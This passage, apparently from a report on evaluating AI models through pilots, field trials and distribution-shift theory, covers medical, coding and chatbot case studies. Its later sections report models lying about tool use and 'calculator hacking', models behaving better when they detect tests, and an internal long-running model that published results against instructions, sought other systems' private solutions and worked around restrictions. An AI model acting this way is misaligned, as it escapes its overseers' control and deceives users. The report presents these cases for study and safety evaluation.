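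Developers can reduce these biases by including ordinary sites and staff, preferably chosen at random, and by running the pilot long enough to cover the seasons that matter. They should also report every pilot. If a pilot is expected to produce one failure on average, it has about a 37% chance of producing none, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of three such independent pilots will have no failures. A company that published only a pilot without failures would make the model look safer than the evidence supports.

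### Missing and delayed labels

Unlike a test set, a pilot doesn't come with the correct answers, so the people running it have to find them. Cabitza and colleagues point out that labels from routine medical practice are often provisional or ambiguous, and that different experts can legitimately record the same condition under different codes. A live trial scored against such labels may therefore measure how often the model agrees with the hospital's records rather than how often it is correct.

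Labels can also be missing in a way that depends on the model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the detector flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. The hospital uses CT scans to check for pneumonia in everyone flagged, but in only 90 of the 900 others, chosen at random. On average, those 90 include one of the ten missed cases. Counting only the cases found by CT would suggest that the detector caught 40 of 41, or 98%. But each scanned patient in the unflagged group represents ten, so a better estimate is 40 of 50, or 80%. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single missed case, but the hospital couldn't make it without scanning some unflagged patients.

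If failures take time to appear, a pilot can end before those in its last cases show up. Suppose 3,000 cases arrive evenly over six months and a failure can take three months to show. Only the first 1,500 have a complete record when the pilot ends, so the bound on the failure rate from those cases is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. The bound is also 1 in 500 if all 3,000 records are complete but staff notice only half of the failures.

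Once people act on a model's outputs, they can change the labels. If a model warns that a patient will get worse and the doctor treats her in time, the warning may look like a false alarm. A radiologist who has seen the model's answer may be more likely to agree with it. Developers who want to measure the model's own accuracy should collect some diagnoses from people who haven't seen its outputs.

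### NIST's three levels of testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme called ARIA, which combines fixed tests with trials by people. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims. Red teaming has people try to make it fail. Field testing looks for good and bad effects of regular use.

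*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the programme's pilot, ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest recipes that fit a user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it had to give factual travel advice.

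The full report from NIST (2025) describes how the levels differed. Model testing used a fixed list of 16 prompts across the three scenarios, such as a request for a hamburger recipe suitable for someone with a nut allergy. Red teamers were told to break the application's guardrails, which specify both what it may reveal and what it must withhold, so refusing to give permitted information also counted as a violation. Field testers pursued their own goal in each scenario, sent as many messages as they liked, and then answered a questionnaire.

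Annotators also reviewed 508 of the dialogues. NIST combined their judgements with the questionnaires into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. It published example scores for three applications:

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

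NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each had a different task. Within each application's row, though, the scores can be compared, and the level with the worst score differed from row to row. Someone who ran only the fixed prompts would have underestimated the risk of application B in field testing and overestimated that of application C, at least by this measure. The users' and annotators' scores also differed. For application B in field testing, the risk score was 5.00 based on the users' answers and 3.58 based on the annotators' judgements. For the other two applications, the users' scores were lower than the annotators'.

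Three examples can't show how often the levels disagree, and the scores have no margins of error. NIST lists measuring uncertainty as future work. The team also decided after testing which questions would count towards the score, but a developer who wants a forecast should decide this beforehand.

The pilot also shows that labels can be missing even when someone reads the whole conversation. Before any calibration between them, annotators made 741 judgements on whether an application had violated a guardrail. They answered yes in 185 cases and no in 445, and could not tell in the other 111 (15%). The share of violations isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because these dialogues include attempts to break the guardrails.

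ARIA's field testing is less realistic than supervised use at a working site, and NIST describes its conditions as "pseudo-real world". Testers reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip, which measures stated intentions rather than outcomes. NIST expects that field testing with enough interactions will show what content people encounter, and how often and for whom it does good or harm.

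### Real-world testing under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk AI systems and rules for testing them on people before they go on the market. Article 60 covers tests in real-world conditions outside regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where developers work under a plan agreed with the authorities. According to *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), a guide to the original rules by the law firm WilmerHale, Article 60 applied to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education and employment.

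The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened Article 60 so that developers may also test systems covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the rules for medical devices. A company whose pneumonia detector is a high-risk medical device could therefore test it under Article 60, alone or with a hospital, at any time before the detector goes on the market. The company would also have to follow any other EU or national law on such tests.

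A new Article 60a covers products under Section B of Annex I, which now includes machinery. Each member state decides whether to allow real-world testing of these products. A state that allows it must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before putting the framework into effect. The developer must agree on a testing plan with the relevant authority.

People who take part in an Article 60 test must first give informed consent. The text of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* requires that they receive clear information about the test's nature, its aims and any inconvenience it may cause. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* explains that consent is needed because such tests can have consequences for individuals. Requiring consent can bias the result, because people who agree to a test may differ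 from those who will encounter the system later. A developer could check for this by comparing the two groups' ages, diagnoses or other known characteristics.

Tests inside a sandbox can face a different limit. One condition for processing personal data there is that the processing must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people concerned, which WilmerHale calls "particularly challenging." A replay or a silent trial can meet this condition, but supervised use would be difficult because staff are meant to act on the outputs.

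Article 60 falls under the Act's general date of application, which was 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It also gives each member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with other states.

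## What have pilots found that tests on datasets had missed?

A pilot's value is easiest to judge when the same model, or a very similar one, has also been tested on stored data. Researchers have compared the two kinds of test for medical models, coding assistants and chatbots.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening can find the damage before a patient loses sight. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 1,500 eye doctors, so Google developed a model that grades photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 photographs from the country's national screening programme. The model caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the human graders, but it raised slightly more false alarms.

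The photographs came from the population the model would serve, which removes one common cause of distribution shift. But the test included only photographs clear enough to grade.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the model was used at eleven Thai clinics, based on observation and interviews with nurses. In the first six months, the model rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, which made good photographs harder to take. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to go to a distant hospital, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed results, because the software sent each photograph to a remote server.

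Suppose, as a simplification, that the model can't grade the photographs of 21 out of every 100 patients with the disease and catches 97% of the other 79. It then finds about 77 of the 100 cases. The clinic's rule for rejected photographs determines what happens to the 21 patients the model couldn't grade, and the model's accuracy on gradable photographs doesn't reflect that rule.

A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the model's accuracy in live use on 7,651 patients whom Thai clinics screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The model gave its result during the visit, and a retina specialist also checked every photograph as a safety measure. The model was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened the patient's sight, so its ability to recognise the disease seems to have carried over well from stored photographs to working clinics. Because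 of the specialists' checks, the study can't show what would happen if clinics relied on the model alone.

Tests on more datasets could have revealed part of the problem. A test on every photograph from a few ordinary clinics, including the blurred ones, would have given a good estimate of the rejection rate, but it would not have revealed the slow connections or the nurses' concern about long journeys.

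### Members of the public with a chatbot

A language model can also advise patients directly, without a nurse. Bean and others tested this in a randomised trial published in 2026, separate from their review of 445 benchmarks. A later version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the trial's design and results. In the trial, 1,298 members of the public received descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever other sources they liked.

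When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's, and were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care.

The difference arose in the conversation, where participants often left out details the models needed and had trouble using the models' suggestions. For example, someone with a severe headache might not know to mention a stiff neck. A benchmark question normally contains all the relevant facts, so it doesn't test whether a model can get them from a worried person.

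More datasets of the usual kind would probably not have helped. Bean and others compared their results with scores on medical exam questions and with conversations in which another language model played the patient, and neither predicted how badly real participants would do. The trial still differed from real use, because the participants weren't ill and nothing depended on their choices. Real patients know their own symptoms better, but may also be more frightened or hurried.

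Experts don't necessarily perform better with a model's help. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and others with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit, but the result shows that a hospital can't assume a model that scores well will improve its doctors' diagnoses.

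### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had a better result. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to review the officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may ignore the advice.

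Language models did well on written medical cases, often better than physicians. Penda had reviewed an earlier version of the tool's advice in 100 real visits and rated none of it unsafe. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice from that version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the new version over almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other clinicians, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

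In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

These benefits were not clear in the first month. Researchers who watched clinicians at work found that the tool was often too slow, because response times rose sharply when many clinicians used it at once. Testing before the launch had not revealed this. Engineers rewrote the software to answer in less than three seconds on average.

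Penda also found that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the advice came too late to be useful. The advice also called for tests that the clinics couldn't do and patient history that they didn't normally collect.

Even when an alert was sound, clinicians often didn't act on it. At first, 35% to 40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians, showed them how they compared with colleagues, and praised those who used the tool well. The share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for those who couldn't see the alerts.

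| Period | Reduction in diagnostic errors | Reduction in treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 4% (−3% to 11%) |
| Main period, after repairs and with coaching | 16% (7% to 24%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The intervals overlap, and Penda changed the software and started coaching around the same time, so the table can't show how much each contributed. A clinic that bought the tool without the coaching might get a result closer to the one in the first row.

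The size of the benefit is also uncertain. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, chose the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated written notes, so a tool that encourages fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would not by itself favour either group, since the panel didn't know who had the tool.

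In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

### A trial that measured patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial at Penda, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed, which a panel of experts judged from several kinds of event.

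Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. The adjustment accounts for each patient's clinic and clinician, which matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 patients in the group with the tool, while another had 401 control patients and 1,088 in the group with the tool.

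The odds ratio's 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Agweyu and colleagues had expected more failures in both groups, and the low number made the estimate less precise.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Such an improvement can have little effect on health when about 98% of patients avoid treatment failure anyway. For instance, patients who get the wrong medicine for a mild infection often recover within two weeks.

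Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Because Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial, the result is a better guide to ordinary use than the earlier study, in which clinicians received coaching.

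Testing on more datasets could have measured the quality of the advice, since the experts' review of alerts was a test of this kind. But it could not have predicted how many alerts busy clinicians would follow or what would then happen to their patients. Even the trial was too small to detect a modest change in the most serious outcomes. There were only 33 hospitalisations and deaths, and the researchers report that detecting such a change would take more than 100,000 patients.

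The result may also not hold in other clinics. The estimated effect varied little between Penda's sites, but they all belong to one private urban network that already audits its clinicians' work. A rural clinic with less support might gain more from the tool, or might lack the internet connection and electronic records required to use it.

### Experienced programmers on their own projects

Benchmarks also gave an incomplete picture of coding assistants. By early 2025, leading models could fix more than half of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. That year, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether such models made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

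Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. METR listed several likely causes, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, unwritten rules that the AI had no access to, and the time spent checking and correcting its work. The developers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions.

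The 19% figure is for early-2025 tools and is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR found that developers were probably faster with newer tools, but it considered the data too unreliable for a firm estimate. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI, and others did not submit the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. Losing these people and tasks tends to make a study understate the benefit of AI.

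In separate work published in 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests. The agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would, so the result doesn't show that half of these solutions were useless.

More benchmarks with automatic tests would probably have missed these problems, because such tests check whether code works, not whether it suits the project. Maintainers could find them without a live pilot by reviewing stored solutions. But METR could discover the slowdown only by timing developers at work, and the developers themselves thought they had worked faster.

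### Forecasts from replayed conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's large record of chatbot conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. In this form of replay, they took users' conversations with the previous model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about having used a tool. Their forecast for each kind was the share of new replies that contained it.

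The replays were compared with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a dataset of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The dataset covered nine of the 20 categories, which gave 27 comparisons over three releases of GPT-5-series models. In 13 of them, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The replays predicted the right direction in 12 of these 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test gave no forecast.

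For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at data from actual use. However, the team had already improved the method once after the model's release, so the final forecasts were not strictly pre-release. The table shows four of these forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
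| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21, which was less accurate than assuming the previous model's rate would continue. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a much smaller typical error, a median factor of 1.5 across the releases.

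Across the 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. They were closer in 11 categories and further off in 9. Williams and colleagues emphasise that the replays were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer can't know which rates changed until after release, and choosing those categories leaves out the ones where a forecast of no change does best. The method therefore seems most useful for warning that a particular problem may become more or less common, and less reliable for predicting exact rates.

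Williams and colleagues also separated the error into two parts by running replays on conversations from after the release. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the new model's rate of misbehaviour in replays of old conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ its rate in replays of new ones, and $r$ its actual rate in use. Then

$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r} = \underbrace{\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}}_{\text{change in conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r}}_{\text{unrealistic replay}}$$

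If the replays had been perfectly realistic, the second factor would have been 1, and the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking therefore came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Williams and colleagues think the main difference was in the procedure for generating replies, which they have since corrected.

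Replays are also harder for a model to recognize than traditional tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it picked out 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones, but at least 98.9% of the items in six sets of traditional tests.

The researchers replayed agents' sessions by having a second language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. This model had access to the original session and a copy of the code. A third model then tried to tell the replayed sessions from real ones and was right about half the time, as it would be by guessing. This is good evidence that the replays were realistic, but realistic replays don't guarantee an accurate forecast.

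A better dataset could have found much of what the Challenging Prompts missed, since a replay is itself a test on stored inputs. Replays have an advantage because the researchers take a random sample of real conversations instead of collecting past failures. The average error was larger with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, than with OpenAI's recent data (a factor of 2.44 compared with 1.75). According to OpenAI, replays can't measure problems that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. They also can't show how users will change their behaviour in response to a new model.

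### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Some failures appear only when a model works alone for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model that can work on one problem for hours or days. The model went through OpenAI's existing evaluations before a limited number of employees began using it under monitoring.

During this trial, the model took actions that its users had not authorised. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. In both cases, it kept looking for ways around restrictions that would have made earlier models stop and return to the user.

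OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. In some incidents, each step had looked acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious cases over the next several weeks.

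The account doesn't give the number of sessions or incidents, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. The replays also used situations that had helped OpenAI design the safeguards, so good results on them are weaker evidence than good results in new situations would be.

OpenAI's existing tests were designed for models that work for shorter periods, and more of them would probably not have helped. Longer tests might have revealed the behaviour, but only if they gave the model many hours, a realistic working environment and a reason to go beyond its instructions. OpenAI has since built some longer tests from the incidents. Earlier models had shown little sign of the behaviour, because they usually gave up when they met a restriction.

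### Inputs, people and workflow

Some of these gaps came from inputs or working conditions that the tests did not include, some from how people used the model, and some from the workflow (the order and timing of the work and the systems around it).

| Case | Inputs | People | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye screening | Photographs too poor to grade | Nurses discouraged some patients from taking part | Slow connections and long journeys after a referral |
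| Public with a chatbot | Messages without important details | Participants had trouble using the suggestions | Not part of the trial |
| Penda Health | Tests and patient details that the clinics didn't have | Clinicians ignored sound alerts | Slow answers and notes written too late |
| Experienced programmers | Projects with unwritten rules | Developers misjudged the time that AI saved | Time spent checking and correcting code |
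| Replayed conversations | Changes in what users asked | Not part of the replay | Differences between the replay software and the product |
| Long-running model | Tasks much longer than those in the tests | Not reported as a cause | Controls that checked one action at a time |

The groups overlap. For example, the incomplete messages in the chatbot trial were inputs to the model, but they were incomplete because of what people chose to write. Separating the groups is still useful because each needs a different kind of test.

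Developers can find many input problems before a pilot if they keep the difficult cases in the data they collect. The Thai clinics' rejected photographs and OpenAI's old conversations are examples. This works less well when people write their inputs in response to the model, as the failure of the simulated patients suggests.

Workflow problems often appear soon after a pilot starts, and some have a technical fix. Penda's slow responses were noticed within the first month, and engineers could solve the problem without changing the model. But such problems may depend on the number of users. Penda's tool slowed down only when many clinicians used it at once, so a pilot with three clinicians might never have revealed the delay.

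Problems with how people use a tool take longer to measure because behaviour changes with experience. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. The first group had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study, even though coaching continued. A pilot of a few weeks would have missed both changes, and an average over all the clinicians would have hidden the second.

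## What can be claimed when the deployment distribution is unknown?

A pilot covers only the places and months in which it runs. A company that sells its pneumonia detector for years can't list every hospital that will buy it, let alone the scanners and patients those hospitals will have. It can make claims about those hospitals only if it assumes something about how their data relate to the data it has tested the detector on.

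### Good scores before a collapse

The coloured digits used in several earlier experiments show why more tests can't replace that assumption. The task is to classify a red or green digit as below five or not. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies on shape matches the label 75% of the time.

Suppose a tester has five settings, in which colour matches the label for 90%, 88%, 85%, 82% and 80% of the images. A model that looks only at colour gets exactly these scores. It beats a model that uses shape in all five, and a 95% prediction interval for the next setting runs from about 72% to 98%. In the sixth setting, colour matches the label for only 10% of the images, so the model's accuracy falls to 10%. Its earlier scores were close together because colour matched the label at similar rates in those settings. Testing on fifty more settings like them would have narrowed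 the interval, which would still have excluded 10%.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, varied the settings available for ordinary training and tested each model where colour matches the label for 10% of images:

| How often colour matched the label in the training settings | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 26.5% |
| 90%, 80% and 70% | 16.3% |
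| 90%, 80% and 20% | 52.6% |

These figures overstate how well the models would do in an unknown setting, because the researchers used labelled images from the new setting to choose between trained versions. When they chose without those images, training on the first pair gave 10.0%. Even with a reversed setting included in training, the models reached only 52.6%, far below the 75% possible using shape alone. A developer would think to include such a setting only after suspecting the shortcut.

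### How much untested inputs can matter

Now assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed and only some kinds of input are new. The detector is right on 95% of the kinds of X-ray that the company tested, and 10% of the X-rays in use are of other kinds, such as images of children. If it gets all of those wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. If it gets them all right, its accuracy is 95.5%. With accuracy $a$ on tested kinds and a share $q$ of untested ones, the overall accuracy $A$ satisfies

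$$(1-q)\,a \;\le\; A \;\le\; (1-q)\,a + q$$

The width of this range is $q$, no matter how many tests $a$ is based on. The company can narrow it only by testing the detector on children's X-rays or by not using the detector on them.

Under these assumptions, a promise of at least 80% accuracy is safe as long as untested kinds make up no more than about 16% of the X-rays. But that share, $q$, depends on future use. If it is 30%, accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. This range applies only to overall accuracy. At a children's hospital, where every X-ray is of an untested kind, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

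If the data include no X-rays of children, test results alone can't rule out that a detector gets every child's X-ray wrong, though nobody expects this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof of this kind of limit. The proof uses two imagined worlds that have the same labels for every kind of X-ray in the data and opposite labels for all the others. A method that learns only from the data produces the same detector in both worlds, because the data are the same. Any answer the detector gives on an untested kind of X-ray is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on these X-rays therefore add up to 100% across the two worlds, so the rate is at least 50% in at least one of them. A radiologist may have good reasons to think one world far more plausible, but those reasons come from medical knowledge, not from the test results.

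### Bounds based on distance

Researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a measured distance between the old and new data. The best-known results come from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes their first theorem, which bounds the error in a new place by the sum of three terms:

$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) + \mathrm{TV}(P_X, Q_X) + \text{difference in labelling}$$

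$R_P(f)$ is the error at the tested hospital and $R_Q(f)$ is the error at the new one. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of inputs at the two hospitals. The last term is how often the two hospitals would label the same X-ray differently. In the example with children's X-rays, the error on the tested kinds of X-ray is 5%, the distance is 10% and the labelling is the same. The bound is therefore 15%, close to the exact worst case of 14.5%.

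The bound is often useless for images. If the new hospital prints its name in the corner of every X-ray, the distance is 1, and the theorem allows an error of 100% even if the detector ignores the corner. Ben-David and colleagues' second bound avoids this by counting only differences that matter to the models under consideration. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives it as

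$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

Here $\tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q)$ is the most that the rate of disagreement between any two models in the class can change from one hospital to the other. The model $f^*$ is the one in the class with the smallest sum of errors at the two hospitals, and $\lambda$ is that sum.

The proof takes three steps. At the new hospital, $f$ can be wrong only where $f^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds the rate at the old hospital by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q)$. At the old hospital, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and the distance term gives the bound.

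Anyone with unlabelled X-rays from both hospitals can estimate the distance, but calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new hospital. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that researchers often assume that $\lambda$ is small.

With the coloured digits, that assumption would be a serious mistake. Suppose the models can use only colour and shape, and colour matches the label for 90% of images in the old setting and 10% in the new one. The colour model's error in the old setting is 0.10. Colour and shape agree on 70% of the old images and 30% of the new ones, so the distance term is 0.40. Taking $\lambda$ to be zero would give an error bound of 50%, but the actual error in the new setting is 90%. The best single model for both settings uses shape and is wrong 25% of the time in each, so $\lambda$, the sum of those two errors, is 0.50. The correct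 bound is therefore 100%, which is true of any model and so doesn't help.

Some methods train a network to make data from two domains look alike, which reduces the distance between them but can increase the joint error $\lambda$. *Joint Contrastive Learning* cites a measurement in which $\lambda$ was much higher for features learned this way than for those of a standard image network. Collecting some data from the target domain is usually a better use of effort. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes results by Ben-David and Urner in which, even under very favourable assumptions, model complexity alone can't determine how much training data is enough unless some target data are available.

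### Random settings and adversarial ones

A company that doesn't know its next customer can't collect target data. It could assume that hospitals are drawn at random from a larger population, as the prediction intervals did. Under this assumption, *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) proves a bound on the average error over new settings for a model trained on $n$ settings, without requiring a normal distribution. The bound holds with confidence $1-2\delta$ and includes the term $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. At 95% confidence and with 100 hospitals, this term alone adds 44 percentage points to the bound. That is too loose to support a useful performance claim, but the bound confirms that more patients at the same hospitals can't make up for too few hospitals.

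A second result concerns a single new setting. If $\bar R$ is the average error over all settings and $\tau$ the standard deviation between them, then with probability at least $1-\kappa$ the error in a new setting is at most

$$\bar R + \tau\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}$$

The six hospitals from the earlier example had an average accuracy of 86.3% and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If these were the true values for the whole population, at least 95% of new hospitals would have an accuracy above 67%, and at least 99% would have one above 42%. The guaranteed accuracy falls to zero before the bound covers every hospital, so Li and colleagues describe the bound as holding for most settings but not necessarily all.

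Random draws describe deployment poorly when someone has a reason to look for the model's weak points. Customers of the online shop might learn, for instance, that the word "fraud" gets a complaint to a person faster. Theorists model such cases by letting an adversary choose the setting. An unrestricted adversary could pick a setting where every answer is wrong, so theorists have to limit the choice. Li and colleagues discuss work by Rosenfeld and others in which the adversary may choose only mixtures of a fixed list of settings.

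For a finished model, this limit gives a real floor. If a new hospital's cases are a mixture of those at the tested hospitals, with shares $w_i$, its error is

$$\sum_i w_i R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i$$

If the deployment distribution is a mixture of the tested hospitals, the model's accuracy can't be lower than at the worst hospital in the mixture. With the earlier results, that would mean at least 79%, apart from sampling error. This bound doesn't apply to a hospital with a new kind of scanner, because mixing hospitals without that scanner can't reproduce its data. Similarly, mixing digits with 90% and 80% agreement between colour and label can't produce 10% agreement.

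Another approach is to assume that some relation holds in every setting, such as the one between a digit's shape and its label, and train the model to use only that relation. IRM, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included in their comparison, attempts this. However, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can match the ideal one on nearly all its training data and still fail when a new setting is far enough from the old ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* finds simple problems where IRM does worse than ordinary training in new settings.

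*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found a similar pattern in medical data after adding artificial shortcuts and reversing them in the test. When the shortcut was extremely strong, ordinary training did worse than chance. Methods designed for new settings did better, but still far worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

### Tests over a stated range of changes

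A company can also say exactly which changes its model withstands. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) did this in *Augment like there's no tomorrow* for networks that detect cancer in tissue images. They altered every image in a dataset, for example by compressing it, changing its brightness or strengthening one of the stains, and measured the network's score again. Since nothing else had changed, any difference in the score was due to the alteration. They used 15 alterations, most at several strengths.

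Networks trained with standard methods were very sensitive to small changes in the images. Training on more varied and more heavily altered images raised the AUC by up to 50 percentage points on the altered data, and these networks also performed well on data from other hospitals and on clinical cases. One might claim from such a test that the AUC stays above 0.90 on images compressed by no more than a stated amount. That claim would not cover differences that nobody thought to simulate, and the tests include only selected strengths and combinations of changes.

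Pohjonen and colleagues contrast this with external validation, which tests a model on data from elsewhere. They argue that external validation can expose a failure but can't establish that a model is robust, because nobody can fully describe how the outside data differ or know why the model succeeded. They are right that it isn't proof, but if a model passes on data where a suspected shortcut fails, that is good evidence that it doesn't rely on that shortcut. Outside data can also differ in ways that no list of alterations includes.

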